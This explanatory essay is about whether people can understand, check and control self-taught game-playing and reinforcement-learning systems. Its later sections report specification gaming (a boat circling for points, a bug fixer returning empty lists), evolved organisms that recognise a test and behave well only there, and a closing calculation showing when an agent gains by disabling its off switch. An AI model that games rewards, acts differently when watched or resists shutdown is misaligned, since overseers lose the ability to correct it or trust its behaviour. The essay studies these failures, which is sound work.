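Donald Michie, whose three standards for machine learning Bratko later applied to AlphaZero, was alarmed by programs like Thompson's long before any self-taught program played at that level. By 1980 he had written a paper on the subject, *Problems of the Conceptual Interface Between Machine and Human Problem-Solvers*. Three years later Michie and Danny Kopec, a chess master and former student of his, wrote *Mismatch between Machine Representations and Human Concepts* for the European Commission. They argued that a machine can hold a correct solution in a form unrelated to the ideas people think with. This is harmless in a chess ending but dangerous when people have to supervise the machine or take over from it in an emergency. They wanted designers to build systems around concepts that operators could use.

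Michie described the forms that suit people as a "human window". Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* applies this idea to chess endings. A program can trade memory for calculation. A tablebase stores every answer and calculates almost nothing, while a pure search program stores little but examines millions of positions. People can't follow either method because they can't memorize millions of entries or search millions of positions. They can use something in between, such as a few dozen rules and a little looking ahead.

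Michie and Kopec's concern didn't depend on learning, since nobody trained Thompson's table, so opacity alone doesn't distinguish self-taught systems from older ones. The more important difference is that a second program can verify the table, while no one can verify AlphaGo Zero's evaluation of an opening. Michie and Kopec's argument is also weaker when someone can check every answer a machine gives, because an operator with a reliable check can reject a bad answer without understanding the good ones. The argument remains strong in an emergency, when someone has to decide what to do next and checking the machine's last answer isn't enough.

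### Learned proofs and independent checkers

DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof combines a learner that people can't fully explain with a checker whose fixed rules people can explain. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A mathematician states a theorem in Lean's notation, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step of the proof, regardless of who wrote it or how convincing it looks.

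In training, AlphaProof's network proposes a step in a proof, and Lean carries it out and returns what remains to be proved. A tree search like AlphaZero's explores possible next steps. If the search finds a proof that Lean accepts, reinforcement learning makes the network more likely to propose the steps in it. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for high school students, including the hardest problem. Some of the three took it up to three days.

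People could trust AlphaProof's finished proofs without knowing why it tried the steps it did. The same was true on a larger scale in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean is designed to catch such mistakes, provided that someone has put the whole argument into its notation.

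Checking and understanding can also go together. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about what quantum computers can do. Lean certified the proof, and human experts have gone through it and understood it, as Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*

Lean can't check whether a theorem matches what its author meant. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when both numbers are natural numbers. Someone who forgets this may state a theorem that involves subtraction and receive a valid proof of something else. For the Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, so people still set the goal, and a reader could verify it by studying a short statement instead of a long proof. Lean also certifies only the proof, so if a more general agent used the internet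 while looking for one, the certificate wouldn't show what the agent had done there.

### Judging a move in an unsolved game

A definition of the correct answer helps most with one of the three parts of control, finding out in time what a system is doing. People can use it to reject a bad result before acting on it, even if the system is faster and more skilled than they are. It doesn't choose the goal for them, as the subtraction example shows, or give them a way to stop a machine. Trading software that runs out of control can do damage while a good check goes unused.

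Go has a correct answer in the mathematical sense, because the equation for $V^*$ applies to it as much as to checkers. But Go has about $2\times10^{170}$ legal positions, so no computer will list them, and nobody has found a shortcut to their values. People can therefore compare AlphaGo Zero's value estimates with $V^*$ only in simple positions near the end of a game. They can also check the estimates against those of another strong program, but if that program learned in the same way, it may make the same mistakes, as Lardner's computers did.

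The result of a game is a poor test of any single move. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue played a fine quiet move but later made a mistake that would have let Kasparov draw. Kasparov didn't see the draw and resigned, so the game counted as a win for Deep Blue, just as it would have if every move had been perfect. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score against AlphaGo Lee is overwhelming evidence that AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player, but the score can't show that its moves were right or how they would hold up against a different kind of opponent.

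In Go, the result of the game is enough to judge a strategy. But if a learned strategy ran a power grid or a military campaign, people would want to judge it before it did any harm, so they couldn't wait for the result. Without a correct answer to compare it with, they would have to understand at least part of the strategy.

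## Can people understand a strategy that no person taught?

Understanding a self-taught player can mean being able to name an idea it uses (such as king safety), predict its next move, or say in advance which positions it will get wrong. Someone deciding whether to let a learned strategy run a power grid most needs to foresee its failures. Predicting single actions also helps, if the prediction comes early enough to stop a bad one. Research on self-taught players has mostly started with naming ideas, which by itself doesn't let people predict failures or single actions.

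### Reading human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's chess network passes each position through 20 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 unlabeled numbers called activations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used a tool called a linear probe to search these activations for human chess concepts.

To build a probe, researchers first pick a concept that a short program can calculate from the board, such as mobility, which measures how freely a side's pieces can move. They run up to 100,000 positions from human games through the network and record the activations $z$ at one layer. Then they look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring the weighted sum

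$$g(z)=w^{\top}z+b$$

as close as possible to the concept's true value $c$. Training the probe doesn't change the network. A penalty on the weights makes the probe rely on few activations, because a more powerful probe might work out the concept for itself instead of finding it in the network.

McGrath and colleagues scored each probe on 30,000 new positions. For concepts with a range of values, the score is

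$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum(c-g)^2}{\sum(c-\bar c)^2},$$

where $\bar c$ is the concept's average value. Suppose the true mobility scores in four positions are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5. Guessing the average every time would give 5, so $r^2$ is 0.9. The researchers also trained probes on the raw board and on a network with random weights. For many concepts these did much worse, so AlphaZero's training had made the concept easier to read.

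Some of the concepts came from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function, and the researchers programmed another 116 themselves. Probes could detect whether a side was in check, could take the enemy queen, or faced checkmate on the next move. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but a probe could also reconstruct Stockfish's overall score, which combines most of what its programmers thought mattered in chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) had reported this result, with an $r^2$ above 0.75, in a longer first version of the paper.

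Many of these concepts became readable quite suddenly, around 32,000 steps into a training run of a million. The researchers tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimates from the difference in pieces alone, and by 128,000 steps the best-fitting value for each piece was close to the one in beginners' books. King safety and mobility began to affect these estimates later than the piece count did. The network picked up standard openings between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who took part in the study, compared games between versions from different stages of training before he saw any of these results, and his account fits the probe results well. He thought the version from 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

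The probes also missed a lot. Some concepts scored close to zero throughout, and a disproportionate number of the low scores involved pawns. The method may be at fault, because its penalty on weights makes it hard to detect anything the network spreads over many activations. Other concepts, including threats, were readable in early layers but faded in later ones. When the researchers searched automatically for patterns without naming them first, they could not explain most of what they found in the later layers. People therefore understand least about the layers closest to the choice of move.

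Even a good probe score doesn't prove that the network uses a concept. A probe for danger to the king might instead be detecting that the queens are still on the board, because the two often occur together. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was correlational.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" compares four networks, trained from different random starting points, on their replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Two of the networks gave about 90% of their probability to a knight move, and the other two gave nearly as much to a pawn move. Experts consider the replies about equally good. The difference matters for control because someone who had studied one of these networks closely could be wrong about another, even though the code, the rules and the reward were the same.

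### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

A probe can only find concepts that someone has already written down. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't.

They started from AlphaZero's search. In any position the search prefers one line of play and rejects others, and the network produces activations for every position along each line. Write $z_t^+$ for the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for those of a rejected one. The researchers defined a concept as a list of weights $v$ for which

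$$v^{\top}z_t^+>v^{\top}z_t^-\quad\text{at every step } t,$$

and looked for a $v$ that used as few activations as possible. Suppose a layer had only three activations, which read (4, 1, 2) on the preferred line and (1, 1, 3) on the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give the lines 4 and 1, so they qualify. Whatever the first activation measures, the preferred plan has more of it. The researchers also allowed for the reverse case, in which AlphaZero picks a plan because it avoids something.

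Searching AlphaZero for concepts produces many candidates, most of them useless. To find difficult ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, differing by 75 Elo points, disagreed about the best move. To test whether each candidate could be taught, they took an earlier, weaker version that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if this worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

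The researchers then applied a second filter, for novelty. They recorded the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, and kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the activations on AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. A concept that passes the filter is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human games, but a person may still have thought of it before.

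Four grandmasters then took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

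| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first and 24 of 51 later. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters could predict its moves.

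In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn push weakened Black's king just enough that White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later and have the better position. Without the pawn push, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward.

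The result is encouraging but weak. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The changes vary so much between concepts that an ordinary standard error would be at least 0.32. That puts the average gain at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with seven using the published figures.

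The researchers also describe no control group. The grandmasters may have improved because they had learned to expect strange moves, or because the later puzzles happened to be easier. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped test these explanations, and the researchers had used that comparison when they taught the weaker network. They acknowledge the small sample and possible priming, and call the experiment a proof of concept.

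If the gain is real, the grandmasters learned to predict some of AlphaZero's moves without anyone naming the idea behind them. The researchers tried to describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle, but their description, exploiting weaknesses and improving the placement of pieces, was general enough to apply to much of chess. McGrath and colleagues could name many concepts but didn't use them to predict AlphaZero's moves.

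### Changing activations in Leela Chess Zero

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by altering that information inside the network and seeing whether the output changes. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program modeled on AlphaZero. They switched off its search and examined the network alone to find out whether it works out future moves internally or just recognizes promising patterns on the current board.

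Leela is a useful subject because it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should hold information about the rook's move to h4 before the knight moves.

The test is called activation patching. The researchers make a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that affects Leela's choice a lot but barely affects the weaker network's. They run Leela on the altered board and save its activations. Then they run it on the original board, but at one layer they replace the activations for a single square with the saved ones. If Leela then gives the right move a lower probability, the original activations for that square carried information it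 needed.

In the tenth layer, replacing the activations on the square where the player's next move would land, two turns ahead, reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The researchers then left out the altered square and the squares where the player's two moves would land, and replaced the activations on the most sensitive remaining square in each puzzle. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. They also found a single number, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, that passes information from the later move's square back to the first move's. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by 1.5 or more in over a tenth of the puzzles.

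They also trained a probe to predict the player's next move from Leela's activations. It predicted the correct landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. So in these puzzles people can read part of Leela's plan, and the patching shows that its move depends on that part.

The findings cover difficult puzzles that Leela solves. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play, and they can't say exactly what procedure it follows. Leela is also self-taught only in a looser sense than AlphaZero. Its developers trained this network to match the search results of an earlier Leela network, using games from self-play and none from humans. For the experiments, the researchers adapted it to see only the current position, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the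 adapted version as equally strong.

### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Finding look-ahead inside a network does not settle what the network will do. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found this with the same Leela network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They passed the activations after each layer through the network's last stage, which turns activations into moves, to see roughly which move Leela would have played if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the right move appeared at an intermediate layer, but Leela's final move was different.

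Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on them, the look-ahead worked much as usual. Leela's value estimate favored the position after the right move in 97% of cases. But 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in about two-thirds of them the final layers replaced the solution with a quiet move. The researchers suspected that Leela had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but not in these. When they changed the activations to weaken this preference, Leela recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

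With search on, the search would spend almost all of its effort on the right move, so forgetting a puzzle's solution would not necessarily lose the game. But the result is a problem for anyone hoping to oversee a network by reading its internals, because an inspector who had found the look-ahead and read off the winning line would have mispredicted the network's move.

This finding is also the closest this research comes to predicting a failure. Someone who knows about the preference for safety can predict that Leela's bare network is more likely to go wrong when the best move is a sacrifice. But Sandmann and colleagues found the pattern by starting from puzzles with known solutions and picking out the ones Leela got wrong, so their method would not work where nobody knows the right answers.

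### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have made more progress with Sokoban, a simpler game in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the level impossible. Several groups have studied networks that learned Sokoban through model-free reinforcement learning, in which designers don't supply a search procedure or a model of the game for looking ahead.

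In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues showed that a network trained to play the box-pushing game Sokoban plans even though it wasn't built to. They used probes to find the network's plans, then altered those plans inside the network, which changed its behavior. The network's planning resembles a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. The plans emerged during training along with an ability to play better when given more time to compute.

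A year earlier, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had found an internal plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps in advance. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra steps in which to compute before it commits to a push. The researchers showed that training had rewarded this behavior, which a person watching only the screen would probably have mistaken for a malfunction.

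A later paper by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), described part of the mechanism. The network has a group of activations for each direction of travel. A high value at some location means a box arriving there will go in that direction. The network starts paths at the boxes and the targets and extends them one step at a time, using weights that encode how each push changes a box's position. It marks obstacles with negative values. This is close to what Michie wanted, a learned method that people can restate in their own terms. But Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial, and Sokoban is far simpler than chess.

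### How Go players changed

Most Go players learn from the moves a network plays, without ever looking inside it. Their own moves since 2017 are another kind of evidence about whether people can understand its strategy.

*Computers and chess masters* reports that Choi and colleagues found the quality of individual Go moves fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain leveled off at about two points, with younger players improving the most. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, which is good evidence that the programs caused the change. Shin and colleagues found that after the programs arrived, more novel play went along with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*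 recounts that Shin and colleagues also saw much more innovation in the openings of human games from 2018 to 2021.

The program from early 2017 came out months before DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, so the first gains are weak evidence about whether people can learn from a program trained without human games. A professional can also improve their openings by memorizing a corner sequence without knowing why it works. The link between novelty and quality suggests that players did more than copy, but it doesn't show how well they understood what they had adopted.

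Human Go players were moving toward the style of self-taught programs before those programs existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compared 300 years of recorded games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, and found that human moves matched the program's more often in more recent games. The match rate rose steeply once people could use such programs, but the earlier rise could not have come from copying them. Professionals had worked out some of this play by themselves, which is evidence against the idea that self-taught play is wholly alien.

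Go and chess may be unusually favorable cases for learning strategies from machines. Thousands of experts devote their careers to these games, programs can generate as many examples as they want, and players can test what they have learned in tournaments. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* points out that games are still a rare example of people adopting strategies that machines discovered.

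### Does the opacity come from the missing human data?

Researchers had already found recognizable concepts in image classifiers and language models, but those networks had learned from pictures or text that people supplied. McGrath and colleagues noted that the concepts might be readable only because of this human data. AlphaZero is a good test of that theory because it learned without human data. Many of its concepts were still readable.

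Self-teaching doesn't clearly explain the moves that people found most alien either. In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished the commentators, but that version had first learned from human games. A year later the world's top player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master and said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports. Master had also started from human games. Deep Blue, which astonished grandmasters in 1997, used a hand-written evaluation function, and the endgame tables that frustrated chess experts involved no learning.

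Nobody seems to have used the same probes to compare two networks of the same design, one trained on human games and the other by self-play. Playing strength would complicate the comparison, because the self-taught network would probably be much stronger, and that alone might make its later layers harder to read. One candidate for the comparison is a chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations of positions from human games. It is similar to Leela in design and strength, and Jenner and colleagues think it may also look ahead internally, but they didn't test this.

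On present evidence, most of the opacity comes from large networks and deep search. Leaving out human games probably adds to it. The self-taught Go network matched professionals' moves slightly less often than the human-trained one, and Schut and colleagues found concepts that AlphaZero's games express better than human games do. The share of AlphaZero's ideas that these concepts make up can't be estimated, because the researchers searched the positions where they most expected to find them.

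Human data can help supervisors spot unfamiliar decisions. AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves, so it could estimate the chance of a person playing move 37, which it put at 1 in 10,000. An estimate that low could trigger an alert. The player itself doesn't have to learn from people, because engineers could run a separate network trained on human games alongside it. Networks that learn from human text can also write out their reasoning in words.

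### Foreseeing a failure

An operator can know that a network represents king safety and still have little idea when it will leave its king exposed. Researchers found the best-known weakness of superhuman Go programs by training an opponent to beat them, and no one had predicted it by examining the networks. The forgotten puzzles show that people can interpret a network's calculations correctly and still predict the wrong choice.

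Understanding a strategy can also take too long. AlphaZero learned chess in hours, but the first version of McGrath and colleagues' study appeared almost four years after AlphaZero was published. That would be far too slow for Wiener's fast machines. Much of the delay was in inventing the method. Probing is now largely automatic, so engineers could check a new network for a known list of concepts fairly quickly, but somebody would still have to think of the concept that mattered.

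The Sokoban work is the most promising for control, because it gives advance notice. If a network's plan is readable 50 steps before the network carries it out, a second program could inspect the plan and stop a push that would trap a box in a corner. This would work because Sokoban's rules make it easy to recognize a level that can no longer be solved. On a power grid, someone would first have to define which plans count as failures, including any that earn a high reward.

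## Does the system pursue what its designers meant?

Specification gaming occurs when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. A system can also go wrong when the reward is correct. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skill in a new setting but uses it to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Designers can tell the two failures apart by the system's score, which is high in specification gaming and low in goal misgeneralization. They deal with gaming by changing the reward, and with misgeneralization by changing the situations the system trains on.

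Go leaves no room for gaming the reward, but few other tasks have a score that fits so well.

### CoastRunners

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing around the course. OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

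DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which is a payment for steps toward a goal that makes learning easier. Such payments can change which policy is best, but one kind of payment avoids this. Give every position $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered so far, and pay the agent only for the change (leaving out any discount for delay):

$$F(s,s')=\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

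If the reward depends only on net progress, a boat that returns to its starting point earns zero, however many circles it makes. If the boat instead gets 10 points for hitting each of three targets that keep reappearing, it earns 30 points per circle.

OpenAI suggested that human demonstrations might have prevented the problem, because nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the course. That seems right, although OpenAI did not report testing it on the boat. An agent that copies people would be unlikely to circle in a lagoon if none of them did, but it would also miss any good strategy that none of them had found.

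### Hide-and-seek

In CoastRunners, one agent exploited a fixed game. Self-play adds opponents that keep improving, so a trick that is useless early in training can become valuable later. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with a simulated game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019).

Each team had one to three agents and played in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. Each hider received +1 at each moment when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team scored. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area. The researchers gave no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

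| Strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts | About 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps away and lock them | About 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" on boxes to the forts | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

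The researchers had expected the fourth of these strategies to be the last. In box surfing, a seeker climbed a locked ramp, stepped onto a box, grabbed it and pushed it along while riding on top. This was possible because an agent could push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. Agents also took advantage of small errors in the physics simulation, and hiders sometimes fled the arena behind a shield of boxes.

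Whether surfing counts as specification gaming depends on what the researchers wanted. The seekers were supposed to find the hiders, and they did. But if the aim was to learn skills that would work with real boxes, surfing was a failure that the reward couldn't measure. For anyone supervising such a system, the late appearance of surfing is a bigger problem than the surfing itself. Someone who had watched the first 300 million games would have seen no surfing and might reasonably have concluded that the agents' behavior had stabilized.

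The result also depended on how varied the training was. The agents went through all six stages when the walls were placed randomly, but only two when there were no walls, each team had one agent and everything else was fixed.

### Sportsmanship in Gran Turismo

Sony AI knew what behavior it wanted from its racing agent but had trouble writing it down. The agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, learned to drive in a PlayStation racing game from reward, without human demonstrations. Racing has rules of etiquette, and human stewards decide from the context whether a bump deserves a penalty.

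*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward based mainly on the change in the car's distance along the center line of the track, so the car can't earn it by circling as the boat did. But the agent learned to follow fast opponents, collecting the reward without the risk of passing, so the team added a reward for gaining on other cars, along with penalties for leaving the track and for hitting walls or other cars.

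Collisions were the hardest problem. According to Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the team first penalized every collision, which made the agent timid. When the team made the penalties very large as a demonstration, the agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone. The team next tried to penalize only the collisions the agent caused. It wrote several rules for assigning blame, based partly on conversations with stewards, but under each one the agent found a way to hit opponents without being penalized.

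Just over a week before the first public match, in July 2021, expert players told the team that stewards would disqualify its agents. The final version gave agents a small penalty for any collision and larger penalties for rear-ending another car and for contact that was probably the agent's fault. The small penalty closed the loopholes because it applied regardless of blame.

The human drivers won in July by 86 points to 70, and GT Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52. But in the last October race its cars received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalty and trained the agent again, it became notably more aggressive. The agent's restraint therefore came largely from penalties that people had written into its reward. Training opponents also mattered, since agents that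 had raced only against the game's built-in drivers were too aggressive.

GT Sophy is now a permanent part of the game. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) calls sportsmanship the project's hardest problem. It also describes a way to change the finished agent's driving style with as few as 100 laps of new data, where an earlier method needed 80,000. This is progress on one part of control, the ability to change a system after training.

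Researchers have also tried to automate writing the reward. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a one-sentence instruction to win races while obeying the rules and being a good sport. In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten reward functions, the researchers trained agents on five of them, and a second model compared the agents and picked the best. A person then commented on the best agent's driving, and those comments informed the next round.

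All ten runs with human comments produced an agent that stayed within the limits on collisions and time off the track, compared with three of the ten runs in which a language model wrote the comments. In three of the runs with human comments, the agent also beat GT Sophy on average finishing position. The experiment used one car on one track, and the researchers based the limits on the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They needed the limit on time off the track because some agents had taken illegal shortcuts, a failure similar to the one in CoastRunners nine years earlier.

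This comes close to the test of adding human data to an otherwise unchanged system, and a few sentences of human feedback helped a lot. But the language model had already learned from human text, so even the runs without human feedback included plenty of human knowledge about racing.

### CoinRun

A better reward wouldn't have helped in CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

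The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favor the first over the second.

Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall passable. The agent's value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. Its value estimate and its actions reflected two different unintended goals, so someone who used the value estimate to work out what the agent was pursuing would have been wrong.

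Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze, where an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading there until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent pursued the coin after it continued learning in the new levels without any reward there.

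*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to teach a system the intended goal. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in one maze out of 1,000. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 0.001 per maze on average. Training that only gets the mouse within 0.01 of the best possible average score can therefore leave this habit in place.

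Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. They measure this by regret. For a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, with $V$ standing for expected reward,

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in the usual maze and 1 in the rare one, so a method that picks high-regret levels will show it the rare maze repeatedly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't have this kind of wrong goal in any of the levels the method can choose from.

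The regret-based methods worked less well in experiments than the proof implies. In two of three test games, ordinary training gave the agent the wrong goal unless the right and wrong goals required different behavior in about 10% of the levels. In one of these two games, the regret-based methods needed such differences in only 1% of levels or less. In the other, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the regret badly. The approach also requires a correct reward in the unusual levels and some way to generate them, so it gives no protection if the designer never thinks of moving the cheese and the level generator never moves it.

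Human examples wouldn't necessarily have fixed CoinRun. If people had played the original levels, they would have run to the right, and a program that copied them could have learned to run right. A network trained on photographs of cows in pastures can make the same kind of mistake when given a photograph of a cow on a beach. Goal misgeneralization therefore comes from learning in situations that are too uniform, with or without human data. A hand-written program that looks up the coin's position can't acquire the wrong goal this way, although its programmer may still give it one.

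### Evolved programs and a diet of vinegar

Specification gaming doesn't require learning. In digital evolution, a computer makes slightly altered copies of programs or simulated creatures and keeps those that score best on some test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories about it from researchers in the field. Karl Sims wanted to evolve creatures that moved quickly, but some evolved into tall towers that gained speed by falling over. In another case, an automatic bug-fixing program had to repair a sorting routine, and because the tests checked only that the output was in order, it produced a routine that returned an empty list.

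Charles Ofria's case bears more directly on control. He wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop copying themselves there. Cohen had worried that a capable agent might behave well whenever it recognized a test. Ofria's organisms could not plan, but they evolved similar behavior because his test removed those that copied quickly during it.

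People sent in these anecdotes because they were striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often such things happen. They do rule out reinforcement learning as the cause.

An optimizer can meet its objective in ways its designer didn't intend, even if it doesn't learn or evolve. In the early 1950s George Dantzig, who had invented the standard method for solving linear programs, used a computer to plan a diet that would leave him feeling full. He measured fullness by the weight of the food minus its water content. He later recalled that the first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day, because nobody had thought to limit salt.

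So the cause is a poor objective and a search strong enough to find its flaws. Wiener had warned of the same problem with machines trained on a badly written war game. Learning matters because it extends the search to problems where nobody can list the possible answers. Dantzig saw at once what was wrong with the vinegar, but box surfing appeared only after 380 million games.

Training on human data helps mainly by narrowing the system's search to things people do. This protection weakens once designers add training on reward, and language models trained that way have also learned to exploit flaws in how they are graded.

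### An agent with something to lose

Dantzig could cross out the vinegar because his program had no way to stop him. Some agents might have the means and a reason to prevent a correction. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing a job and nothing otherwise, and there is a one-half chance that somebody will stop it first. Its expected reward is 0.5. If it can disable its off switch, but doing so reduces its reward by 0.1, it will finish for certain and receive $1-0.1=0.9$. More generally, if the probability of interruption is $p$ and disabling the switch reduces the reward by $c$, disabling it gives a higher expected reward whenever $p>c$.

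The calculation doesn't involve fear of death, or the will that Samuel thought a machine would need before it could escape control. It would give the same result for a hand-written planner. Designers could add a penalty of more than 0.4 for touching the switch, but they would then have to define what counts as touching it, and Sony AI's experience with assigning blame for collisions suggests that this might be hard.

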